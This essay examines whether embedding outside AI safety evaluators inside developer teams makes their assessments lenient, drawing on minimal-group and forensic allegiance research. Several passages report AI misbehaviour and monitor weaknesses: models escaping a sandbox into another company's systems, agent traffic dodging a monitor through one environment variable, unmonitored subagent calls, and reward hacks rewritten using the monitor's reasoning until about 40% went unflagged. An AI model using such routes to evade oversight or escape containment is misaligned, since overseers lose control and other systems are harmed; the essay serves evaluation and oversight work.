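# Does Embedding Evaluators in Developer Teams Bias Their Safety Assessments?

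## What is an embedded evaluator, and how could the position affect a safety assessment?

Developers, the companies or projects that build advanced AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon, and check whether the safeguards around the models work. A safety assessment includes these tests and the resulting judgement of how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Developers do much of this work themselves, but in 2026 some also began giving people from outside organisations desks, laptops and internal access.

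An *internal evaluator* is an employee of the developer, often on its red team, which looks for failures by attacking a system as an adversary would. An *external evaluator* belongs to an outside organisation and works remotely, sending test questions to the model or reading documents the developer supplies. An *embedded evaluator* also belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's to its software, records and staff. The level of access varies. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

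Embedding was rare before 2026, and outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, models under test inside OpenAI escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a stake in that argument because its pilot places six of its staff inside OpenAI for four months, but the order of events supports it. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun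 to receive it.

An embedded evaluator draws a salary from one organisation but works mostly alongside people from another. The worry is leniency, a systematic tendency to judge the same evidence more favourably than someone without this tie would.

### The case for working inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for embedding. It begins by noting that developers now use their most capable models internally, as agents that write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with fewer restrictions than the public version has. The danger from such an agent depends on which systems it can reach, whether its logs are monitored, and who responds to alarms. An outside evaluator with remote access can measure what the model can do, but can see little of what would stop it from causing harm.

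Their best example comes from METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from its surroundings) changed the label, so the agent's activity bypassed the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

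Charnock and colleagues doubt that a developer could build a replica of its systems for outsiders to test, because the real systems change constantly and an outsider would struggle to verify that the copy matched them. They add that a company can safely show more on its own premises than it can send over the internet, and that people on site can ask follow-up questions and compare the documents with what the staff do. They also expect embedded teams to find weaknesses before an incident and to investigate faster after one.

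This is a strong case that insiders can see more, but they may not report everything they see in the terms an outsider would use. The paper acknowledges that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. It treats this as something for the contract to manage and does not estimate how large the effect might be. It also recommends continuous presence over short visits, with good reason, because the systems change quickly. However, continuous presence also gives evaluators the most time to grow close to the developer's staff.

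### Where judgement enters an assessment

An evaluator assessing a developer's monitoring system, the software that reads the logs of internal AI agents and flags harmful behaviour, must first choose what to test. Charnock and colleagues ask whether the monitor covers the traffic that matters, whether it detects harm in that traffic, and whether a flag reaches a suitable reviewer in time. METR's published account of its pilot at Anthropic addresses the first two questions but mentions no assessment of what happened to a flag afterwards. One person with three weeks has to leave something out. But an evaluator who has come to trust the people running the review queue has another reason to put off testing it, and readers of the report could not tell which reason applied.

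Evaluators also decide how hard to try, which can substantially change what they find. Charnock and colleagues describe a test that Anthropic ran on its own training monitor. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, which are tricks a model uses to earn its training reward without doing the task properly. The testers then had a model rewrite the hacks that had been caught, reading the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks they tried this way fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the rewriting test unrealistically adversarial, and it may be right. Still, an evaluator who stopped after the first test would report the 90% catch rate without learning that a persistent model can often get past the monitor. Stopping early is also hard to detect, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to dispute.

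Evaluators have to interpret their results, and many results are ambiguous. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The claim relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because it was also supported by METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. That seems reasonable, but a slightly less sympathetic reviewer could have judged the evidence inadequate.

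The next step is rating severity. Developers set some thresholds in advance, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes. One such threshold is whether a model can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Setting a threshold in advance stops anyone from moving it after the results come in, but someone still has to judge whether an ambiguous result crosses it. The risk of humans losing control of AI systems is harder to rate. Cotra, who took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

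Evaluators have more choice in how they word a conclusion than it may seem. "We found no way past the monitor" and "we tried four attacks in three weeks" can describe the same work. Developers also often comment on drafts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but had altered none of their conclusions. They were external evaluators working from a single document, so evaluators can face this pressure without being embedded, though being embedded may change how it feels to refuse a requested change.

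Finally, the developer may remove confidential passages, and the evaluator must decide which deletions to contest and whether to tell readers that a deletion matters. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research acceleration, and METR used its right to disclose the removal. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard reporting format in which evaluators publish their background, design choices and justifications. Readers could then inspect many of the decisions described above, but they still could not see which attacks nobody thought to try.

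A real fault must get through all six decisions to reach the public with its proper weight. In a hypothetical example where the steps are independent and a fault has a 95% chance of getting through each one, about 74% of faults get through all six. If the chance per step drops to 90%, only 53% do. A bias too small to notice at any single step can therefore remove about a fifth of all real faults from the published assessment.

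### Five routes to leniency

Several different causes could produce the tilt, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

One possible influence is group membership itself. An evaluator who wears the company's badge and attends its meetings might rate its monitor more favorably, even with no friends there and nothing to gain. Psychologists isolate this effect with minimal groups, which they form at random or on a trivial basis so that members share no history, contact or interests.

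Friendship and familiarity form between people, usually over time, and can predate embedding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An evaluator with such ties to a developer's staff would already have those friendships when the embedding began.

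The familiar conflicts of interest involve money and career, such as wanting another contract, owning shares in the developer, or hoping to work there later. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces funding and employment links between AI companies, the charities their investors support, and the organisations that evaluate the companies. These links are evidence of an opportunity for bias and give the public good reason for doubt, but they do not establish that any assessment changed as a result. Bak-Coleman is as concerned with whether the public can trust the evaluators as with whether they are biased.

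An evaluator who takes no money from the host developer can still depend on it. METR is funded by donations, but the companies it assesses have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. If the developer can withdraw access, the evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms. Dependence can also bias an assessment without influencing the evaluator's motives. If the developer supplies incomplete or flattering records, even an entirely fair-minded evaluator will publish an assessment that is too favourable. Strictly speaking, this is not leniency, since anyone else would judge the same records the same way.

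Finally, a developer may bias an assessment through its choice of evaluator. Cotra warns of AI companies "engaging overly-friendly evaluators", who would favor the developer even before joining its team. Charnock and colleagues raise the related concern that a developer that can choose when to commission reviews may do so when it expects good results.

In principle each cause leaves a different mark.

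| Route | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|
| Group membership | Leniency appears on the first day, among people who know nobody at the developer and have no stake in it, and does not need time to grow. |
| Friendship and familiarity | Leniency grows with months of contact. It is stronger towards the work of teammates than towards the work of strangers in the same company, and follows the friends if they change employer. |
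| Money and career | Leniency rises with the size of the stake, also among paid evaluators who never visit. It falls when a rule bars the evaluator from later jobs or contracts with the developer. |
| Dependence on the host | Unpaid evaluators show it too. It falls when the developer can no longer cut off access. Where selective records are the cause, an outsider who reads the same records reaches the same verdict, and fuller records change it. |
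| Selection | The chosen evaluators already judged the developer more kindly than their peers did before the work began. The gap disappears when someone else picks the evaluators by lot. |

Actual engagements mix these causes. The developer chooses a partner it already knows, controls its access and seats its staff among possible future colleagues, so any of the causes in the table could explain a lenient report. Separating them takes deliberate design. Random assignment removes selection, and if pay, access and evidence are also the same for everyone, any remaining bias must come from membership or familiarity. These two causes matter most for judging embedding itself, because if money explained all of the bias, paying evaluators separately would remove it and working inside the team would be harmless.

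### Why better access can lead to harsher reports

Embedding can also make an assessment more critical, because evaluators inside a team find more faults. Suppose an external evaluator finds three faults and calls all three serious, while an embedded evaluator finds ten. Someone with no ties to the team would call nine of those ten serious, but the embedded evaluator has grown fond of the team and calls seven serious. The embedded evaluator's report is lenient, but it is still more alarming and more useful than the external evaluator's.

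Comparing published verdicts cannot settle whether embedding biases evaluators. A harsh report may still be more lenient than the evidence warrants. If an embedded evaluator's report is milder than an outsider's, it may be correct, because the evaluator may know that a second safeguard blocks the fault the outsider found. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers have substantially more context on their own training runs than third parties can feasibly build up. Some of an insider's apparent partiality will come from this kind of context. A fair test would give embedded and outside evaluators the same evidence and compare their assessments.

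### How large a bias would matter

Researchers often express such a comparison as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely the scores are spread). For example, two groups of evaluators might score the severity of the same findings from 0 to 10. If those without a tie to the developer average 6.0, those with a tie average 5.4, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* = (6.0 − 5.4) / 2 = 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

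How much an effect of 0.3 changes a verdict depends on where the findings lie relative to the threshold above which a score counts as "serious". If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and their average is *m* standard deviations above the threshold, the share of serious ratings is Φ(*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lenient shift of *d* standard deviations lowers the share to Φ(*m* − *d*).

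| Average score, in standard deviations above the threshold | Share "serious" without the shift | Share "serious" after a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 95.5% |

The top row could represent a batch of findings spread evenly around the threshold. Half would count as serious without the shift and about 38% with it, so the shift moves roughly one finding in eight out of the serious category. The bottom row could represent one blatant fault that many evaluators score separately. Nearly all would call it serious with or without the shift.

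Small biases therefore matter most in borderline cases. But the share of evaluators who miss the seriousness of the blatant fault also nearly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase may be worth worrying about too if only one evaluator examines a fault that could lead to catastrophe.

An evaluator's fondness for the host developer seems more likely to affect borderline findings than clear ones. During the pilot at Anthropic, METR's evaluator discovered a bug that left the calls of subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for parts of its task, entirely unmonitored. It is hard to see an evaluator dismissing that bug out of fondness for the host. Bias is easier to imagine in assessing the monitor that stopped catching 40% of hacks after they were patiently rewritten, because that assessment depends on how realistic the evaluator thinks the attack was.

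## Does being placed in a group by chance change how people judge its work?

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel began experimenting with minimal groups around 1970. In *Mere Membership*, a review of this research, Dunham (2018) explains that Tajfel wanted groups whose members had so little in common that they could serve as a control condition. He planned to add one feature at a time until people started to favour their own group, but they did so before he had added any.

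### How the experiments worked

Tajfel described the first results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), an article in Scientific American. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published a fuller account, *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, in 1971. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 took part in one experiment, in batches of eight. They went to the same school and already knew each other. The researchers showed them clusters of dots and asked how many there were, then privately gave each boy a randomly chosen label, "overestimator" or "underestimator". In another experiment, 48 boys said which paintings they preferred, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group".

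Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys, never himself. He saw the recipients only as code numbers with a group label, such as member 51 of group X. He did not know which of his schoolmates shared his label, and nobody would find out what he had chosen. Members of a group did nothing together. A boy who favoured his own group therefore earned nothing by it and could help a friend only by luck.

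Boys in the Klee group might have favoured each other because they thought they shared a taste in art. Billig and Tajfel removed this possible reason in 1973 by telling people that chance had decided their group. Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that people still favoured their own group, and that the random label influenced them more than a shared taste without a label did. So knowing that a placement was arbitrary may not do much to reduce an evaluator's bias.

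### What one choice can reveal

Each page of the booklet showed a matrix, a row of paired amounts from which the boy had to pick one pair. One of Tajfel's matrices had 13 pairs, starting at 7 and 1, passing through 13 and 13 in the middle, and ending at 19 and 25. If the first number in each pair goes to someone in the boy's own group and the second to someone in the other group, each step along the row gives his own group one more point and the other group two more.

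| Own group gets | Other group gets | Total | Own group's lead | What the choice serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | The biggest lead over the other group |
| 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 | A small lead, at a small cost |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 | Fairness |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 | The most for one's own group, and the most in total |

A boy who picks 7 and 1 gives his own group member 12 fewer points than he would at the other end of the row, purely to keep that member ahead of the other recipient. A Lumen Learning textbook gives a less extreme example, in which a boy chooses 8 and 3 when he could have given both recipients 13.

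A single choice can be hard to interpret, because a boy who picks 19 for his own group and 25 for the other may want the most money for his group or for everyone. Researchers therefore show the same matrix again with the groups swapped, so that the last pair gives 25 to his group and 19 to the other. That pair now has the most money for his group, the highest total for both groups and the largest lead for his group over the other. A boy who only wants money for his group picks the last pair both times, while one who wants his group to win picks a pair closer to the start of the row in the original version and stays near the end in the swapped one. The distance between his two choices, called a pull score, measures how strongly he is drawn to a lead. If he picks the sixth pair in the original version (12 and 11) and the twelfth in the swapped one (23 and 18), his score is 12 − 6 = 6, out of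 a possible 12.

People who always choose equal amounts and people who always maximise the total both score zero on this measure, so researchers use other pairs of matrices to tell them apart. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*, which used the modern version of the test, describes three pairs that set different combinations of these motives against each other.

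When Tajfel and colleagues analysed the boys' choices, the total paid out had no significant influence. The boys cared about their own group's profit, but they cared most clearly about getting more than the other group, even when this cost their own group money. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, stresses that fairness also strongly guided their choices. Her example of favouritism is giving 11 to one's own group and 9 to the other, instead of 12 and 11. In a later study, *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, people were given a plain choice between competing, sharing equally and maximising the total, and sharing equally was more common than maximising.

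People thus typically compromise, choosing an option that is close to fair but slightly favors their own group. If evaluators behaved similarly, each of their reports would look reasonable but be slightly too lenient, which would be harder to spot than an occasional whitewash.

### How large is the effect?

Mullen, Brown and Smith (1992) combined 137 tests of in-group bias and found a moderate average effect, stronger in real groups than in artificial ones. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined experiments on cooperation in which helping someone meant giving something up. People cooperated more with members of their own group (*d* = 0.32).

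In their breakdown, the effect was 0.42 in experiments where participants depended on each other's choices, and 0.19 in those where one person divided money and the recipient had no say and no chance to respond. The second setup is closer to the position of an evaluator with nothing to gain, so its result is more useful here than the average. On the severity scale from the previous section, a shift of 0.19 would reduce the share of "serious" ratings from 50% to about 42% in a batch of findings spread evenly around the threshold. This assumes that severity ratings shift as much as gifts of money do, which nobody has established.

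Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the gap came from extra kindness to the in-group, with little hostility to the out-group. This matters because extra kindness would make an evaluator lenient towards the host developer, whereas an evaluator who was unfair only to rival developers could still assess the host correctly. Most experiments can't separate kindness from harshness because they only compare how people treat the two groups.

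Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, examined what strengthens or weakens the effect across 84 experiments. They scored each experiment 1 if the factor it tested clearly increased discrimination, 0.5 if the evidence was mixed and 0 if it did not, then averaged the scores for each factor. The averages measure how far researchers agree, not how large an effect is, so a factor could score 1 even if every study found only a tiny increase.

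Agreement was strongest, at 0.80 across 15 studies, on the effects of how prominent the group was in people's minds and how strongly they felt they belonged. People discriminated more when they had chosen their group than when someone else had assigned them to it, and more when the members shared a common fate. Agreement was lower, at 0.63, on the effects of reminding people of social norms. Reminders of loyalty or competition tended to increase discrimination, and reminders of equality reduced it in one study. Agreement on the effect of being in a high- or low-status group was only 0.47, because the studies had conflicting results.

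Some of these conditions are common in AI evaluation. Evaluators often choose the work because they share the developer's stated concern about safety, so their membership is less arbitrary than assignment by coin toss. Uncertainty is also common. In two studies in Pechar and Kranton's review, people favoured their own group more after being made uncertain, for example by a confusing film or a puzzle they could not solve. In another, this happened only among people who especially wanted certainty. An evaluator judging whether a model might escape human control has more to be uncertain about than someone who watched a confusing film, but can run more tests.

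Most of the participants in these experiments were students in rich Western countries, but recent studies have recruited more varied groups. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, used webcams to track people's eye movements as they made choices. Favouritism appeared in every country, according to a summary by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas in *Minimal Group Effect*, an open textbook chapter. Its size varied, partly with how individualistic the country was and how effective its government was. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, found the effect in a large and racially diverse sample of children, and it was unrelated to the children's racial preferences. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*,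 proposed a bigger test, with more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations.

### Not everyone does it

Individuals vary around the average effect of 0.19. Kranton and colleagues (2020) had the same people divide money in several settings, including one with minimal groups and one with groups based on political views. Some participants treated in-group and out-group members differently in both settings, while others ignored the groups in both. The first type, whom the researchers call "groupy", seem to carry this tendency into any group they join. Supporters of a political party favoured their own side more than independents with the same opinions did, even in the minimal groups, where politics was irrelevant.

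This matters for small teams. Suppose half of all evaluators lean by 0.38 and the other half do not lean at all. The average lean would still be 0.19, but any single evaluator's assessment would be either unbiased or twice as biased as the average. METR's first pilot at Anthropic placed only one person inside the company. A second evaluator would help only if that person had a different disposition, or if the two had to argue out their disagreements. Nobody has shown that a test of groupiness would identify lenient safety evaluators, so it would be premature to use one to select evaluators.

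### Rating a group's work

Ferguson and Kelley (1964) tested something closer to judging whether a monitor works than dividing pennies is. They had groups work on the same kinds of task, then asked members to rate both groups' products. People overrated their own group's product even when they had not helped to make it, so pride in their own work cannot explain the bias. This result is especially relevant to embedded evaluators, who have not built the safeguards they assess. However, the group members had met each other, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of membership as cleanly as Tajfel's did.

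Tajfel and Turner describe a study in which Turner tested a similar kind of rating with 144 male undergraduates. Two teams of three discussed the same issue, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated both teams' work. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own team more than science students did, who thought it less important. On some of the measures, students were also more biased when the other team resembled theirs. Because they had taken part in the work they rated, some of the bias may have come from favouring their own work rather than their team's. If the pattern carries over, an evaluator would be most lenient when comparing the host with a close competitor on something the evaluator cares about, such as which company is more careful.

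Dunham lists several dozen other effects on judgement that experiments with minimal groups have since found, and some involve judgements like those in a safety assessment. People rate their own group's work and abilities more highly, interpret ambiguous events in its favour, trust its members' testimony more, and more often keep silent about its members' misdeeds. An evaluator with the same habits would read an unclear log as harmless, accept an engineer's explanation too quickly and leave an awkward incident out of the report.

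This list supports only limited conclusions, because Dunham gives no effect sizes and the studies cited for work products and ambiguous events are largely about children. Otten describes another experiment, in which preschoolers watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The children normally trusted the accurate person to name a new object, but this preference disappeared when the accurate person belonged to the other group and the inaccurate one to their own. An adult evaluator has more practice at setting group membership aside and, more importantly, can often check what a colleague says against the code.

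Group membership can also affect how well people use information. In experiments by Greenaway and collaborators, which Otten also reports, participants who built an object from written instructions did better when they believed the instructions came from someone in their own group. An embedded evaluator might therefore understand the developer's documents and system better than an outsider would, even though the same membership may bias the evaluator's verdict.

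Rank within a group can influence ratings too. In *Status in experimentally produced groups*, Sherif, White and Harvey (1955) studied small groups whose members had developed a hierarchy. On a task with no clear standard, members' estimates of each other's performance depended partly on status. By analogy, an evaluator might rate a safeguard more favorably if a respected senior engineer built it than if a newcomer did. Hiding who built it would remove that influence, even if the evaluator remained loyal to the company as a whole.

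One finding suggests that safety assessment may be less vulnerable than these results imply. According to Otten, members of minimal groups mostly favour their own side when they hand out good things or rate good qualities, but membership has no reliable effect when they hand out punishments or assign bad qualities. Much of a safety assessment consists of judging faults, which is closer to assigning bad qualities. However, the evidence is inconsistent. Tajfel and colleagues found favouritism with both rewards and penalties, and Pechar and Kranton's agreement score for the type of outcome was only 0.42, the lowest of any factor.

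If the difference is real, the wording of the question could matter. Evaluators can use the same evidence to answer "How well does this monitor work?" and "How bad is this gap in the monitor?", but the first question calls for praise and the second for criticism. Having evaluators rate each fault separately before they give an overall opinion would take almost no extra effort and might reduce the bias. Based on the minimal group experiments, this is a reasonable guess, but it still needs to be tested with evaluators.

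### Would an evaluator lean without any prospect of reward?

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain why people favour a group that offers them nothing. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they feel better when their own group comes out ahead. The theory requires that people identify with their group, that the situation allows a comparison, and that the other group seems worth comparing with. It predicts that an evaluator who identifies with the developer will be lenient even if the developer can never offer anything in return, but that an evaluator who belongs to the team in name only will not.

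The main rival explanation is expected reciprocity, in which people help members of their group because they expect help in return. Tajfel's boys could not reward themselves, but each boy's payment depended on what others gave him, and he may have assumed that his own group would be generous. Favouring that group would then be a sensible, if unspoken, exchange. If this explanation is right, evaluators should show no leniency when the host cannot reward them or cannot trace their verdicts.

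Several experiments have tried to separate the two. Pechar and Kranton report that Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) varied whether recipients knew which group the giver came from. People favoured their own group when both sides knew, but not when only the giver did. That fits reciprocity well, because recipients who don't know that the giver is a fellow member have no reason to credit the giver with loyalty. The drop from 0.42 to 0.19 in the experiments that Balliet and colleagues combined also fits, although the remaining 0.19 is hard to explain by reciprocity. Gagnon and Bourhis (1996) also found evidence against reciprocity, since people whose own payment did not depend on others discriminated as much as those whose payment did.

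Much of the conflict may come from lumping different behaviours together. Dunham points out that ruling out reciprocity reduces or eliminates favouritism in cooperation, but leaves people's higher opinion of their own group intact. He suggests that people cooperate with their group because they expect support from it, but think well of it because their good opinion of themselves spreads to whatever they are linked with. He presents this as a promising idea that still needs proper testing.

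Two of these explanations rely on self-esteem, and the evidence about it is mixed. If people favour their group to feel better about themselves, they should feel better afterwards, but Dunham reports that studies have not generally found this. He also cites evidence that people with higher self-esteem are more biased, which fits the explanation that people extend their self-regard to their group. But Pechar and Kranton cite four studies in which people with low self-esteem discriminated more. The disagreement may arise partly because their review covers only the division of resources, while some of Dunham's evidence concerns attitudes.

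For embedded evaluators, the distinction between cooperating with a group and thinking well of it matters more than which theory is right. A safety assessment is supposed to be an opinion, and reciprocity does not seem to explain bias in opinions. If Dunham is right, paying evaluators from an independent fund would not reduce that part of the bias. But the report also affects people the evaluator sees every day. Softening a sentence to spare a colleague looks more like cooperation, so the prospect of a returned favour should matter there.

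A developer can also reward almost any embedded evaluator, because even one it does not pay depends on its staff for help. A contract can guarantee access to a system, but it is hard to write one that guarantees engineers will volunteer details the evaluator did not know to ask about. So even if reciprocity explained the whole effect, paying evaluators independently would not be enough to remove it.

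### Does having to justify a judgement help?

Making people explain their decisions may reduce bias in some groups but not others. Dobbs and Crano (2001) required some members of minimal groups to justify how they had divided resources. According to Pechar and Kranton, this reduced discrimination among members of high-status groups but increased it among members of low-status ones. Perhaps members of low-status groups found it easy to justify favoring their own group as a way to reduce inequality.

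AI evaluators already write justifications, and would publish more under the Audit Cards proposal, but it is unclear which half of this result applies to them. A leading AI company has high status, so its members might become fairer when they have to explain their reasoning. But an evaluator may feel like a junior guest there, or may see the company as an underdog that takes safety seriously while richer rivals do not. "They are trying harder than anyone else" is easy to write as a justification, but it has no bearing on whether a monitor catches an attack. It would be better to require evaluators to justify each severity rating with evidence about that fault, because general goodwill toward the company is harder to present as a reason for a specific rating.

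### Are people harsher on their own group's wrongdoers?

Some psychologists have argued that group loyalty can lead people to punish a misbehaving member more harshly than they would an outsider, to protect the group's reputation. Researchers call this the black sheep effect, and textbooks, including Lumen Learning's, present it as established. The effect would favor embedded evaluation, because an evaluator who identified with a developer known for its caution might be especially angry to find it being careless.

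Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, doubted the effect because many of the original experiments were tiny. One had 28 participants in two groups. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they report, since only large effects reach significance in them. The researchers ran six larger experiments in France and the United States, with a total of 1,132 participants. In three, American participants read about a fight between basketball fans that either Americans or foreigners had started. Among other things, they rated how much the fans who started it deserved punishment and how large a fine they should pay, up to $1,000. In the French experiments, participants judged someone who either expressed homophobic views or boasted of never changing their mind. This person either was or was not similar to them in age or nationality.

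Across the six experiments, people judged wrongdoers on their own side and the other side almost identically. The combined effect was *d* = −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06. That interval is probably too narrow, because four of the experiments asked for several ratings and the width is about what one would get by counting each rating as a different person. With one rating each, 1,132 people split into two equal groups would give a margin of about 0.12 either way. Even so, the data make a black sheep effect of any practical size unlikely, at least in situations like these.

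The same result counts against leniency. If people had excused their own side by 0.3 standard deviations, these experiments would have shown it, and they did not. The groups were also real, so participants had more reason for loyalty than Tajfel's boys did. The most likely explanation is that the conduct was plainly bad. In the experiments that measured this, participants rated the fans who started the fight as clearly hostile and out of line, whichever country they came from. This fits the previous section's argument that a tie to the developer matters less for blatant faults than for borderline ones. But the participants were judging strangers in a short text and would not have to deal with them afterwards.

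### From schoolboys to safety evaluators

Minimal group experiments tell participants almost nothing except the group label. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, objects that this removes the reasons people normally use to divide things, such as merit and need. It adds that participants may guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly. This second objection is weaker, because Dunham notes that people who know the procedure and have to predict the outcome expect fair choices, so participants trying to please the experimenter would probably have been fair. The objection about missing information is stronger. An evaluator has test results, logs and source code, which should outweigh the label wherever they clearly support one conclusion.

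The stakes are also higher for evaluators. A boy who shifted a choice by a point or two cost a schoolmate a trivial sum, but an evaluator who slightly lowers a severity rating may help a dangerous system get released. Knowing this should encourage more care. However, the higher stakes also make the conclusion matter more to the developers working alongside the evaluator, whose launch the report could delay, and the experiments included no similar pressure.

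The participants also choose between preset amounts rather than report findings, and they can see which option is fair. An evaluator has to decide what to look for, without a list of options that shows which assessment is unbiased. A person who would never knowingly choose an unequal split such as 11 and 9 might still stop testing a day early without noticing that they had made a choice. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of leniency, which could be larger or smaller than the kind they measure.

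Time and familiarity probably increase people's bias toward their own group. Dunham reports that people think more highly of their real groups than of minimal ones, and expects the preference to grow as a group becomes more familiar. A minimal group lasts for about an hour, while an embedded evaluator may stay for months. But the evaluator also belongs to an outside organisation whose reputation depends on finding faults. Two studies in Pechar and Kranton's review found no significant bias when there were three groups instead of two. This is slight evidence that more complicated loyalties could weaken the bias, although neither study put anyone in two groups at once.

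The most important difference between the Bristol boys and evaluators is professional duty. The boys had no training in impartial judgement, no code of conduct and no career that would suffer if they were caught being unfair. Evaluators have some of each, though their profession's standards are still forming. Reminders of equality can reduce favouritism even in a minimal group, so a strong norm of impartiality might reduce it further. Experiments that randomly assign trained professionals to one side of a case can test this directly.

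## Do trained experts lean towards the side they are assigned to?

In an American trial, each side can hire its own expert, and both experts owe the court an impartial opinion. The *allegiance effect* is a shift in an expert's findings towards the side that hired them. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study of psychopathy scores from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas. The prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the defence's experts (*d* = 1.03), a very large gap for people using the same manual.

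But lawyers choose their experts, so the gap may have existed before they hired anyone. Experts also choose their cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and another 42 refused all capital cases. Both groups opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. The experts who remain available are therefore less opposed to the death penalty than the profession as a whole. The same could happen in AI evaluation if the people who most distrust a developer decline to work inside it. Testing whether an assignment itself changes a professional's judgement requires making the assignment at random.

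### Hiring experts under false pretences

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered free training on two instruments for assessing sex offenders to experts who agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for $400. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people signed up and 108 returned.

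Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who posed either as a public defender or as a member of a special prosecution unit. As the defender, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As the prosecutor, he said that the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at future work, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Both groups then read the same files: real court and prison records, victims' statements, earlier psychological evaluations, and an interview transcript that the researchers had made up from each offender's records. The researchers discarded the scores of four experts who guessed that the job was fake.

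The first instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has 20 items and a maximum score of 40. A score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger. Some items require much interpretation, such as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. The second, the Static-99R, has a maximum score of 12 and relies mostly on recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous offences.

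On the three main files, the prosecution's experts averaged about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's. Short gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R. Short reports that none of the Static-99R differences was statistically significant, while *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* reports that one of the four was. The fourth file described a man with very few psychopathic traits, so the defence's experts had little room to score him lower.

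The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, like opposing experts at a trial. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

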